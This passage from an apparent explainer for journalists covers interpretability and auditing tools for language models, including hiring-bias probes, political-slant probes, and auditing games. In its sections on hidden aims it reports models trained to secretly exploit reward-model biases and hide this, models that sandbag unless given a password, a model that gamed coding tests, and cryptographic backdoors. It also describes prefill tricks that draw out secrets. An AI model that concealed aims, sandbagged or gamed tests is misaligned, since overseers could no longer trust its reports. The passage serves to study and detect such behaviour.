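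With this change, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The change also worked when the résumés had no names and signalled race only through a college alumni network. Before the change, the models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so a paired test can't show by itself what the models were responding to. The directions came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, which suggests that the preference was at least partly about race.

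The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. But even closing a 15-point gap by raising one group to the other's acceptance rate would have raised the overall rate by only 7.5 points, so the edit must have made this model more lenient in some other way.

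According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved race gaps in two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. Anyone who uses a race direction from another study should therefore check it on their own prompts and model.

### A dashboard of guesses about the user

Chatbots can also treat their own users differently. When the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese in 2023 what to wear to a work event, it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model held an internal guess about a user's gender, according to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an account for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

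In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe TalkTuner, a chatbot they built with a panel showing how the model appears to classify the user's age, gender, education and social class. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write thousands of conversations with imaginary users, such as a man or an older adult. After each conversation, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the same for another attribute. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B at the last of these words. During a real chat, the panel shows the probes' outputs as percentages.

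The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on made-up conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. With 19 real users, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six messages. The researchers didn't ask participants about their social class, so they couldn't check that reading.

Even 78% is lower than a panel would have scored by always displaying "adult", "college" and "female". That panel would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. Across all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

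The imaginary users are also a problem because the chatbots were told to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, which invites stereotypes. A probe trained on these conversations may detect stereotypically male or female topics and wording. According to Weaver, participants at a Berkman Klein workshop raised this concern about such probes, and one of the workshop's proposals was to use real conversations.

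Users could also change the guesses. Setting gender to "male", for example, steered the model's activations towards the direction for male users and produced a new answer. Many participants used this to look for bias, and nearly half found answers they considered biased. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set social class to "low" and got an eight-day trip. Three said the answers became more detailed when they set gender to "male". In the researchers' own test, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set class to "low", it claimed there were no direct flights.

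These are good leads, but they don't show how the chatbot treats poor people or women in ordinary use. Steering can push activations further than any real conversation would, and a single new answer might have differed even without steering. A paired test would put the same travel question after two conversations that state the same budget but suggest different social classes, and repeat the comparison many times.

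A reading that is wrong about the user can also be informative about the model. One man complained that the panel showed him as female, and the chatbot was indeed suggesting dresses. He would have welcomed suggestions for men, so treating users differently isn't always unfair.

### Political perspective inside a model

Political slant raises a similar problem. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open-weight models to write statements in the voices of 552 American politicians, then trained probes to predict each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale derived from voting records. The probes read attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. On politicians left out of training, the best probe in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the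 true positions, where 1 is a perfect ordering. With shuffled labels, the best probe reached only about 0.15.

When the models imitated news outlets, the same probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had learned more than a list of politicians. When Kim and colleagues steered the models with the probes' weights, the models' statements on issues such as immigration became more liberal or more conservative.

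This is good evidence that the models represent the politics of whoever they are imitating. It is weak evidence about a model's own slant, because a model needs the same information to imitate a senator from either party. In the study, the average probe readings were slightly conservative in all three models on essays written without steering or an assigned viewpoint. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the models' unsteered opinion statements as leaning liberal. The prompts differed, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but a reporter who had only the probe readings could have written that the models lean conservative when readers would see them express liberal opinions.

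Tam's work on Llama 3.1 8B gives a clearer example. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress. The probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the probe to 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking steak. Nearly all of them scored on the Republican side, with an average of 0.169, higher than the 0.080 average for actual Republican tweets. But Tam judged the model's answers to be balanced.

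To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the average reading into parts. About two thirds of it was the same for every prompt and came from the average of the congressional tweets. Most of the individual features' contribution came from one feature that responded to numbered lists and cited sources, a style more common in the Republican tweets and also typical of chatbot answers. The apparent slant therefore came largely from the texts used to build the tools. Running non-political prompts through a probe is a simple way to catch this problem.

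Steering the same model caused obvious slant. It called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when pushed one way and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. It also attributed invented statements to real politicians. Removing the political direction didn't reliably make the model neutral, since it then called the same policy a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that a single direction may capture only part of how the model represents party politics. Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up different political concepts.

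A model's own slant shows in what it writes, which varies with the question and the language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found the most left-libertarian answers in English. Tam points out that quizzes that force a model to agree or disagree can show a lean that disappears when the model can give both sides. A reporter should therefore test the kinds of questions the publication's readers would ask.

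### Why representing a group is different from discriminating

Any capable model that reads a résumé will very probably represent the applicant's gender internally, whether or not gender affects its recommendation. Even a probe that detects gender almost perfectly therefore does not justify a headline such as "AI secretly tracks applicants' gender".

Karvonen and Marks's results show how little we can infer about a model's decisions from the finding. Their directions for race came from simple scenarios and still worked on realistic prompts, so the models very probably represented race in much the same way in both. Yet Mistral's race gap was 2 points in one setting and 11 in the other. A probe could have been equally accurate in both settings without revealing this difference.

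Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia hosts, would make a good test case. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it favoured women but had no significant race gap. The names used in the audit signalled both race and gender, so probes would probably find both in the model's activations. Those findings would not prove discrimination on either basis, since probes could detect race even though the audit found no significant race gap.

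Failing to find a representation doesn't show that a model is fair, either. The probe may have used the wrong layer or too few examples, or the model may represent the group in a way that a single direction can't capture. A model can also disadvantage a group without representing it at all. If it marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and most people who live there belong to one ethnic group, the effect on that group is the same whether or not the model represents ethnicity.

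This last problem also affects paired tests. If both résumés in every pair have the same postcode, changing the name will never reveal a penalty for the postcode. A tester also has to vary details like the postcode, and then find out which groups they affect among real applicants.

### What internal evidence adds to a paired test

If a paired test has found a gap, changing the model's activations can help explain it. In the college example, editing a race direction reduced the gap, which made it less likely that the models were responding only to the colleges' prestige. To support this conclusion, a tester would also change random directions by the same amount and check that the gap remains. Editing race and gender separately would also help, since Karvonen and Marks's formula changes both at once.

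Changing the prompt is often enough to test a suspected cause. Karvonen and Marks deleted a few paragraphs from their prompt, and the result cast doubt on their theory about diversity language. Anyone can do the same with a chatbot.

Internal tools can also suggest which details to vary. A reporter might look up a résumé's active features on Neuronpedia and find one labelled "women's sports" that responds to a line about coaching a netball team. The label could be wrong, and the feature might have no effect on the decision. But it gives the reporter the idea of testing pairs of résumés in which one mentions netball and the other rugby, which a list of male and female names would not have suggested.

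It would be even more useful to predict from a model's internals whether it will discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried this with models that had seemed fair in simple tests. Models with more race- and gender-related features among those that most influenced the decision tended to have larger gaps between groups in realistic settings. But they warn that this pattern could come from selective analysis, because they had only a few models and many ways to analyse them. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

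## Can it expose an aim that a model was trained to conceal?

Only Alibaba knows exactly how it trained Qwen, so outsiders can't check whether a researcher's account of the model's censorship is right. An auditing game avoids this problem and is the closest thing to a controlled test of a claim about hidden conditioning. One team trains a model to have a secret aim, other people or AI agents try to find it, and the organisers compare their answers with the actual aim.

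### A model with a secret motive

The best-known game comes from Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model secretly tries to please its reward model, the software that grades a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, explain how the aim got there:

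1. The model first trained on text that included made-up documents about a non-existent University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

This model may put chocolate in an omelette recipe. To win, an auditor who notices this must still discover why the model has dozens of odd habits. The reason is that it has learned about the supposed biases and exploits them. Reporters face the same problem. If a chatbot keeps recommending one brand, they need to find out why before they can report that the brand is secretly sponsoring it.

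*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that took part found the hidden aim. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the tools that helped. But Anthropic has since explained that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The made-up documents in that data described the motive outright, so a search for "reward model" could find it almost immediately. Reporters can seldom run such a search because they rarely have the training data.

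A human team can play only once, because it then knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that could play repeatedly. It won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

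The SAEs' success also depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the made-up documents. The first SAE may therefore have been little more than a way to search the data. Outsiders who train an SAE for a company's model usually have to use other text, so their SAE may lack the feature that matters.

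### What natural language autoencoders added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could read the motive from the activations instead. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on general text that excluded the made-up documents, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with different sets of tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA |
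|---|---|---|
| None | Found the motive in under 3% of runs | Success rose to 12–15% |
| Text from the first stage only | Searching worked well | No benefit |
| Data from all stages | Worse than with first-stage text only | Success rose |

Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the first-stage text because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

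In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply. In some of the resulting descriptions, the behaviour was described as an example of known reward-model biases. This is an advance, because no earlier tool had reliably done it without the data. But the agent failed at least 85% of the time, and using the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

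The researchers also adjusted the scoring to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the previous scoring had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with the earlier 13%.

Like any NLA, this one started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions may have drawn on its own knowledge of the fake Oxford paper. This doesn't matter much if the goal is only to find a lead. A reporter would still need an NLA made from the suspect model, and training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips.

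The choice of layer mattered even more. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous research on the same game had found a feature for reward-model bias. A second NLA, which read a layer at the more usual depth of two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. A reporter with only the second NLA might have read about chocolate and concluded that the model had a harmless quirk.

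### Looking inside compared with asking questions

A single game can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or promoting itself. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess its behaviour.

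An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model it was investigating. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. That is a more generous standard than having to publish one conclusion.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
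|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the beginnings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. They work because a language model continues whatever text it gets, and training against confessing mostly affects what it writes as the assistant. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can try them. But without the helper, when the agent had to think of the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

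Tools that read or changed the internals helped the agent most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On average, they raised its success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat alone. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

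Internal tools helped with some behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features suggested asking about AI policy, in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two questioning tools. None of the internal tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but it helped to have the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated such users.

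An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE revealed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person who knew programming, might have followed up on those features.

Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive, because they often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. A confession obtained this way is therefore at most a lead for a reporter.

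*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with three kinds of secret-keeping model. One behaved as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. When the researchers began its reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, another model, acting as auditor, identified the secret more than 90% of the time. This also worked on a model that followed coded instructions, but much less well on one that hinted at a secret word. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. The auditor knew what kind of secret it was looking for, which a reporter may not know.

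### Why planted aims may be easier to find

Cywiński and colleagues reported better results for internal tools in an earlier draft. They then found that training the model on a small number of examples had left unusually strong traces of the secret in its activations. After they mixed ordinary conversations into the training, the tools became much less effective on the secret-word model.

In a more systematic study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 10.8% for models that acquired the quirk through changes to the developer's original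 training data, which is closer to how a company might introduce one.

Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The average for these models was 16.3%. This matters for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for example, which may have acquired censorship the same way.

The most successful methods in the study compared the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Reporters can sometimes compare a chat model with its base version, but a hidden aim would be one of many differences introduced by the later training.

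*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison with several other models instead. One planted aim was to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. In all six test runs, the feature that best matched the planted aim ranked first. But the ranking compared prompts designed to bring out the aim with harmless ones, and someone who already has such prompts can see the promotion in the model's answers.

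Karvonen and colleagues suggest why success in these games may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. A planted aim often appears in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for such concepts. When Gemma misread a function because of the names of its inputs, the cause was in the prompt, so no such concept would have stood out. A developer's secret instruction to favour a brand might resemble a planted aim, but a bias learned from millions of web pages probably would not.

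Some evidence comes from real products such as Qwen, whose censorship is a natural test because no researcher planted it. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by removing the chat format and by putting examples of other answered questions in the prompt. They also asked the censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that took less computation. The best ways of getting truthful answers also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model. These results are encouraging for questioning a model, but the researchers already knew which subjects to ask about and what the correct answers were.

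### False alarms

If every model in a test is hiding something, the test can't show how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a model that isn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included both kinds. Two of its five models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

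The team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could question the models and use probes to detect deception, and they had a weaker model, known to be innocent, for comparison. They correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models but missed the other, and they wrongly judged all three innocent models to be sandbagging, mainly because they took odd answers as evidence of it. A probe correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but double negatives also set off false alarms.

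In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But the training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for tossing a coin.

This test was hard because the trainers had set out to fool the auditors. Auditors did much better in a test at Anthropic with models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two innocent models. The contrast suggests that concealment and decoys account for much of the difficulty.

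### Hidden triggers and searches that find nothing

The passwords in the sandbagging game are hidden triggers, or backdoors, which are pieces of input that switch on an otherwise absent behaviour. A trigger could be a phrase, a date or a customer's name. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a reporter who tried a million would cover a millionth of them.

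Even without a trigger, a clean result has limits. Suppose a reporter draws 300 prompts at random from the questions that readers send in, and none produces the suspected behaviour. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the reporter can be fairly confident that the behaviour occurs in less than about 1% of answers to such questions. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of question, and a trigger would normally be something readers don't type.

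Reading the internals doesn't solve this, because activations depend on the prompt and may contain little or no trace of the hidden behaviour without its trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an NLA could miss the trigger if the model can't put it into words, even if other methods can detect it.

Testing a model only by submitting inputs also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone can add a backdoor that works like a digital signature, so that only the holder of a secret key can produce the trigger. If the cryptography is sound, nobody limited to submitting inputs could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original.

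Someone who could examine the altered model's workings might notice the part that checks the signature. But for one simple type of model, the researchers proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. This second proof means that no practical test can certify every possible model as free of backdoors, though it doesn't cover large language models such as Llama or Qwen and isn't evidence that any company has hidden a backdoor this way. A newspaper can defend saying that it found no sign of a hidden aim in its tests, but not that the model has none.

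### From the game to a newsroom

A newsroom would start with several disadvantages. Auditors in most of these games knew that there was a secret to find, and many also had the training data or a clean version of the model, while a reporter usually has a tip that may be wrong. The organisers could also check every guess, but a newsroom that runs ten AI investigations and gets ten different theories has no known answer to compare them with.

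However, much of the work no longer needs a team of specialists. The AuditBench agent ran on a small commercial model, its code is public, and its best tools needed only text. Newsrooms could also measure their own reliability before investigating a real product. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, including versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. A coworker could give a reporter several of these and a few ordinary models under neutral names, then count the reporter's missed secrets and false accusations.

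## How do people without training read these tools?

Somebody who opens a lens on a website has to judge alone whether a word on the screen means anything, whereas the organisers of an auditing game know the answer and can tell a lucky guess from a real finding. The best evidence on how beginners manage comes from PatchLens, the browser tool with the Colosseum example. Lincroft and colleagues ran two small studies with philosophy students while developing it, and then a randomised trial with 61 people from an online recruitment site.

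### Thirteen philosophy students and a logit lens

The first study was a summer-school workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine-learning research. PatchLens did not exist yet, so the students worked in a notebook, a page of code that users run piece by piece. They learned to apply the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and then explored a question of their own. Ten completed the work, and nine of those found potentially interesting behaviour.

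None of the students could turn what they saw into a general finding. One who had entered pairs such as "actor: actress" followed by "pilot:" saw "steward" in several layers, but was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Firm conclusions would have required testing dozens of occupations, putting the female word first in half of the prompts, and counting how often a stereotyped job appeared. Another student generated many variants of a prompt, but this produced too many graphs to read.

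Interesting words are easy to find because a lens shows so many words. A 15-token prompt in a model with 32 layers gives 480 readings, or 4,800 words at ten words per reading. Somebody looking for stereotypes, politics or rhymes will probably find something suggestive among them by chance. One student used a "roses are red" verse and noticed the fragments "uu" and "aroo" in the middle layers, before the model completed the rhyme. These might be traces of the model working towards a sound, or noise that only someone thinking about rhymes would notice. Nine successes out of ten therefore show that beginners find leads easily, but not whether the leads are any good.

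One of the students called the logit lens "only a partial view", and several asked, without prompting, for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays. Activation patching tests this, and Lincroft and colleagues included both methods in PatchLens in response. So people with no training can grasp the difference between what a model represents and what it uses, at least with experts in the room.

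The experts may have mattered a great deal, and a reporter using a website alone would not have them to ask. When the researchers asked the students what they thought of interpretability methods, several either had no opinion or trusted the lens because of their conversations with the workshop's leaders, not because of its output. The students who had been most confident at the start became less sure that they could explain how a model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

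In the second study, ten students from a later year spent two hours with the first version of PatchLens. Nine of them filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave the tool an average of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Two students lost confidence in the tool after getting misleading output from prompts that ended with a space. An extra space can change which token the model predicts, but a beginner could not have known that this was the cause. The software now removes the space. Patching causes similar confusion because when a patch changes nothing, the result may be genuine, or it may come from a badly designed pair of prompts or a fault in the tool.

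### A trial with 61 non-experts

For the trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults with no formal background in AI and paid them $12 for about an hour. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens, which ran Llama 3.1 70B, and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that shows the parts of a small model, GPT-2, in an interactive diagram. Everyone then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

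The PatchLens group got an average of 7.4 questions right and the Transformer Explainer group 8.7. Guessing would have given about 3.3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the result doesn't show which tool taught more, but it does make a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

Two details weaken Transformer Explainer's apparent lead. All four answer choices for one question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and that question accounted for a quarter of the gap. The researchers also excluded six people, mostly for irregularities such as changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. Including those six shrank the gap from 1.2 questions to 0.5.

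Participants weren't tested beforehand and there was no group without a tool, so the scores can't show how much anyone learned from either tool. The questions also covered general matters, such as whether a model produces one token at a time and what its context contains, rather than how to interpret an unfamiliar lens reading or recognise a false lead. A participant could therefore answer all thirteen correctly and still take "steward" as proof of sexism.

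### What the participants typed

With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78. Only one of the 29 people using Transformer Explainer did so, and that person wrote a single prompt. Nearly everything that Transformer Explainer's users typed was an extra word or two at the end of the sentence already on the screen.

Both tools accept any text, but PatchLens shows nothing until users run a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that they try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example. Much of the difference may therefore come from what users were asked to do in each tool, which is still useful for tool designers to know.

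Participants' prompts were mostly variations on those in the tutorial. One unit demonstrates that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. Its prompt refers to a favourite colour the user supposedly named earlier, then stops where the colour should appear. Participants wrote versions about a favourite kind of pet and a mother's name. Another unit gives the model a pattern of false sums. One participant adapted it by writing "Cats are made up of small mice" and then asking what dogs are made of. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that beginners will vary the content of an experiment if somebody gives them its form.

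This suggests that newsrooms should put good controls into their tutorial examples. If a tutorial on political censorship always paired a question about Tiananmen Square with one about Kent State, its users would probably make pairs of their own. They might not think of a comparison if they saw only the Tiananmen question.

### Feeling that one understands

After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of nine ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. The PatchLens group gave itself an average of 3.45 and the other group 3.30. To compare these ratings with the test scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted the scale so that 1 became 0% and 5 became 100%:

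converted rating = (rating − 1) / 4

Expressed as a percentage, the PatchLens group's self-rating was 61%, while its members got 57% of the answers right. The Transformer Explainer group's self-rating was 57%, and its members got 67% right. Self-ratings were higher than accuracy on six of the nine ideas with PatchLens, but on only one with Transformer Explainer.

The comparison is rough, because a rating of 3 does not literally mean that someone expects to get half the answers right. Fifteen of the 61 people also gave all nine ideas the same rating. Ratings hardly varied between ideas, so the gaps were largest where people scored worst.

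With PatchLens, two of those weak spots were telling a confident model from a correct one, and telling producing a statement from retrieving it. A lens grid that gives "Rome" a probability of 95% shows how strongly the model favours that word. A reader who misses these distinctions could take the percentage as the chance that the answer is true, or think that the model has looked it up.

The two groups also had different complaints. About a third of the PatchLens group reported trouble operating the interface, and one person spent a long time on the drag-and-drop patching without being sure that it had worked. In the other group, 45% complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 10% of the PatchLens group. The PatchLens group rated the mental effort slightly lower, at a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. So a tool may make model internals less intimidating without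 making people better at judging what they see.

### Why near-perfect scores prove little

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a second tool for non-specialists, a web application that analyses OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its three pages show which words in a prompt influenced the answer, which kinds of task the prompt resembles, and a graph of the features active while the model produces the answer. Beside each picture, an image-reading version of Qwen, another AI model, explains the results in English or German.

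Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with little experience with language models scored 0.95 on average, those with some experience 0.98, and the experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system made comprehension easier for users at every experience level.

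The test was too easy to show whether novices understand the graphs as well as experts do. Novices averaged 0.95 on nine questions, which means they got less than half a question wrong on average. Even if experts understood the graphs far better, they could barely have scored higher.

The correlation of 0.30 is also inconclusive. It was not statistically significant, but with only 18 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might have made no difference or a large one. A correlation in a group this small would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant.

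Eidt and Feldhus did not test anyone on the same pictures without the explanations, so they can't show that the explanations closed a gap. Novices might have done equally well from the pictures alone. The participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. And novices who study computer science are very different from novices who work in a newsroom.

ELIA automatically checks its AI-written explanations, a feature that more tools could use. It splits each explanation into separate claims and compares them with the data behind the picture. In total, 628 of 667 claims passed, with pass rates between 86.8% and 100% depending on the type of analysis.

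A claim can pass the check without being shown to be true. For claims about numbers, the program looks up the number. For vaguer claims, it asks the same Qwen model that wrote the explanation whether they are plausible, within some fixed rules. One explanation of the prompt "The capital of France is" included the claim that the word "of" had connected "capital" to "France", ensuring the correct answer, "Paris". The checker marked this as verified because the influence score for "of" was 0.15 and the threshold was 0.08. This confirmed that the score was fairly high, but not that the word ensured the correct answer. Another claim, that early layers analyse the basic elements of a text, passed partly because it matched a general principle about language models, which it would have done whatever the graph showed.

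A reader who sees "verified" next to a causal explanation will probably believe all of it. Separate labels for each part, such as "score confirmed, cause not tested", would be more accurate.

### Older evidence that people trust explanations too much

Researchers studied this problem before chatbots were common. Much of their work was on saliency maps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image or the words in a text that most influenced a model's decision, according to a formula. ELIA's first page is a saliency map.

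Lincroft and colleagues review the main findings. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and used it to support conclusions the methods could not justify. In 2022, Hendrik Schuff and colleagues found that ordinary users systematically misread saliency maps, for example by treating highlighted words as causes when the model did not rely on them.

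These results come from different methods and mostly from older kinds of model, so we can't use them to estimate how often people misread a Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). But the data scientists worked with such models professionally, so technical knowledge alone probably doesn't prevent the mistake. The mistake may even be easier to make with the newer tools, because a plain English sentence takes less effort to believe than a coloured map.

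In some studies of language models, explanations helped people trust a model about as much as it deserved, and in others they just raised trust. Teaching people how the models work doesn't reliably help. In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave people a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails. Afterwards, the participants followed ChatGPT's wrong recommendations as often as before, and ignored more of its correct ones. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

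O. Clerc and colleagues got better results from a two-hour workshop they tested in 2026. Students who attended became better at rewording their questions and judging the answers. The workshop may have worked better because students practised a skill they would use later, while the shorter lesson mainly supplied facts, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. If that is the reason, half an hour of sorting real lens readings from meaningless ones would help a reporter more than a lecture on layers and activations.

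### How the press reported the Jacobian lens

Most people will learn about these tools from news reports rather than by using them. In July 2026, journalists had to explain an Anthropic paper on the Jacobian lens that compares part of Claude's internal processing with conscious access in humans. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that the model can report and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. It calls this access "a purely functional notion" and takes no position on its relation to subjective experience.

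Some headlines reported a different discovery. Qué!'s *Anthropic asegura haber encontrado la consciencia de Claude* (2026) told Spanish readers that the company claimed to have found Claude's consciousness, though the more careful subheading said "something like" a consciousness. In China, 凤凰网's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026) announced that Anthropic had discovered Claude had "grown" consciousness, and that a Google DeepMind scientist approved.

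The Chinese article under that headline is more informative. It explains the spider example and mentions that Neel Nanda's team tested the findings on an open model. But it says the team reproduced all the core conclusions, whereas Nanda also found prompts on which the evidence was weaker in Qwen, the open model, than in Claude. One sentence also gets the main idea backwards, which only a reader who knows the paper would notice. It equates the "J-space", Anthropic's name for the representations the lens finds, with the automatic processing underneath.

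Anthropic's own language made such misreadings more likely. Its announcement described a word in Claude's J-space as being "on its mind". Tom's Guide took the quotation in its headline, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, from the company's video. The rest of the headline said that the AI had created "its own brain space". Anthropic does say that the patterns emerged in training without anyone designing them, but they are directions in the model's activations, not a separate region. InternetUA's *Нове дослідження Anthropic розпалило суперечки про свідомість Claude* (2026) reported critics' complaint that phrases such as "the model thinks" are metaphors that make the model seem human. It also noted that the company does not claim that Claude is conscious.

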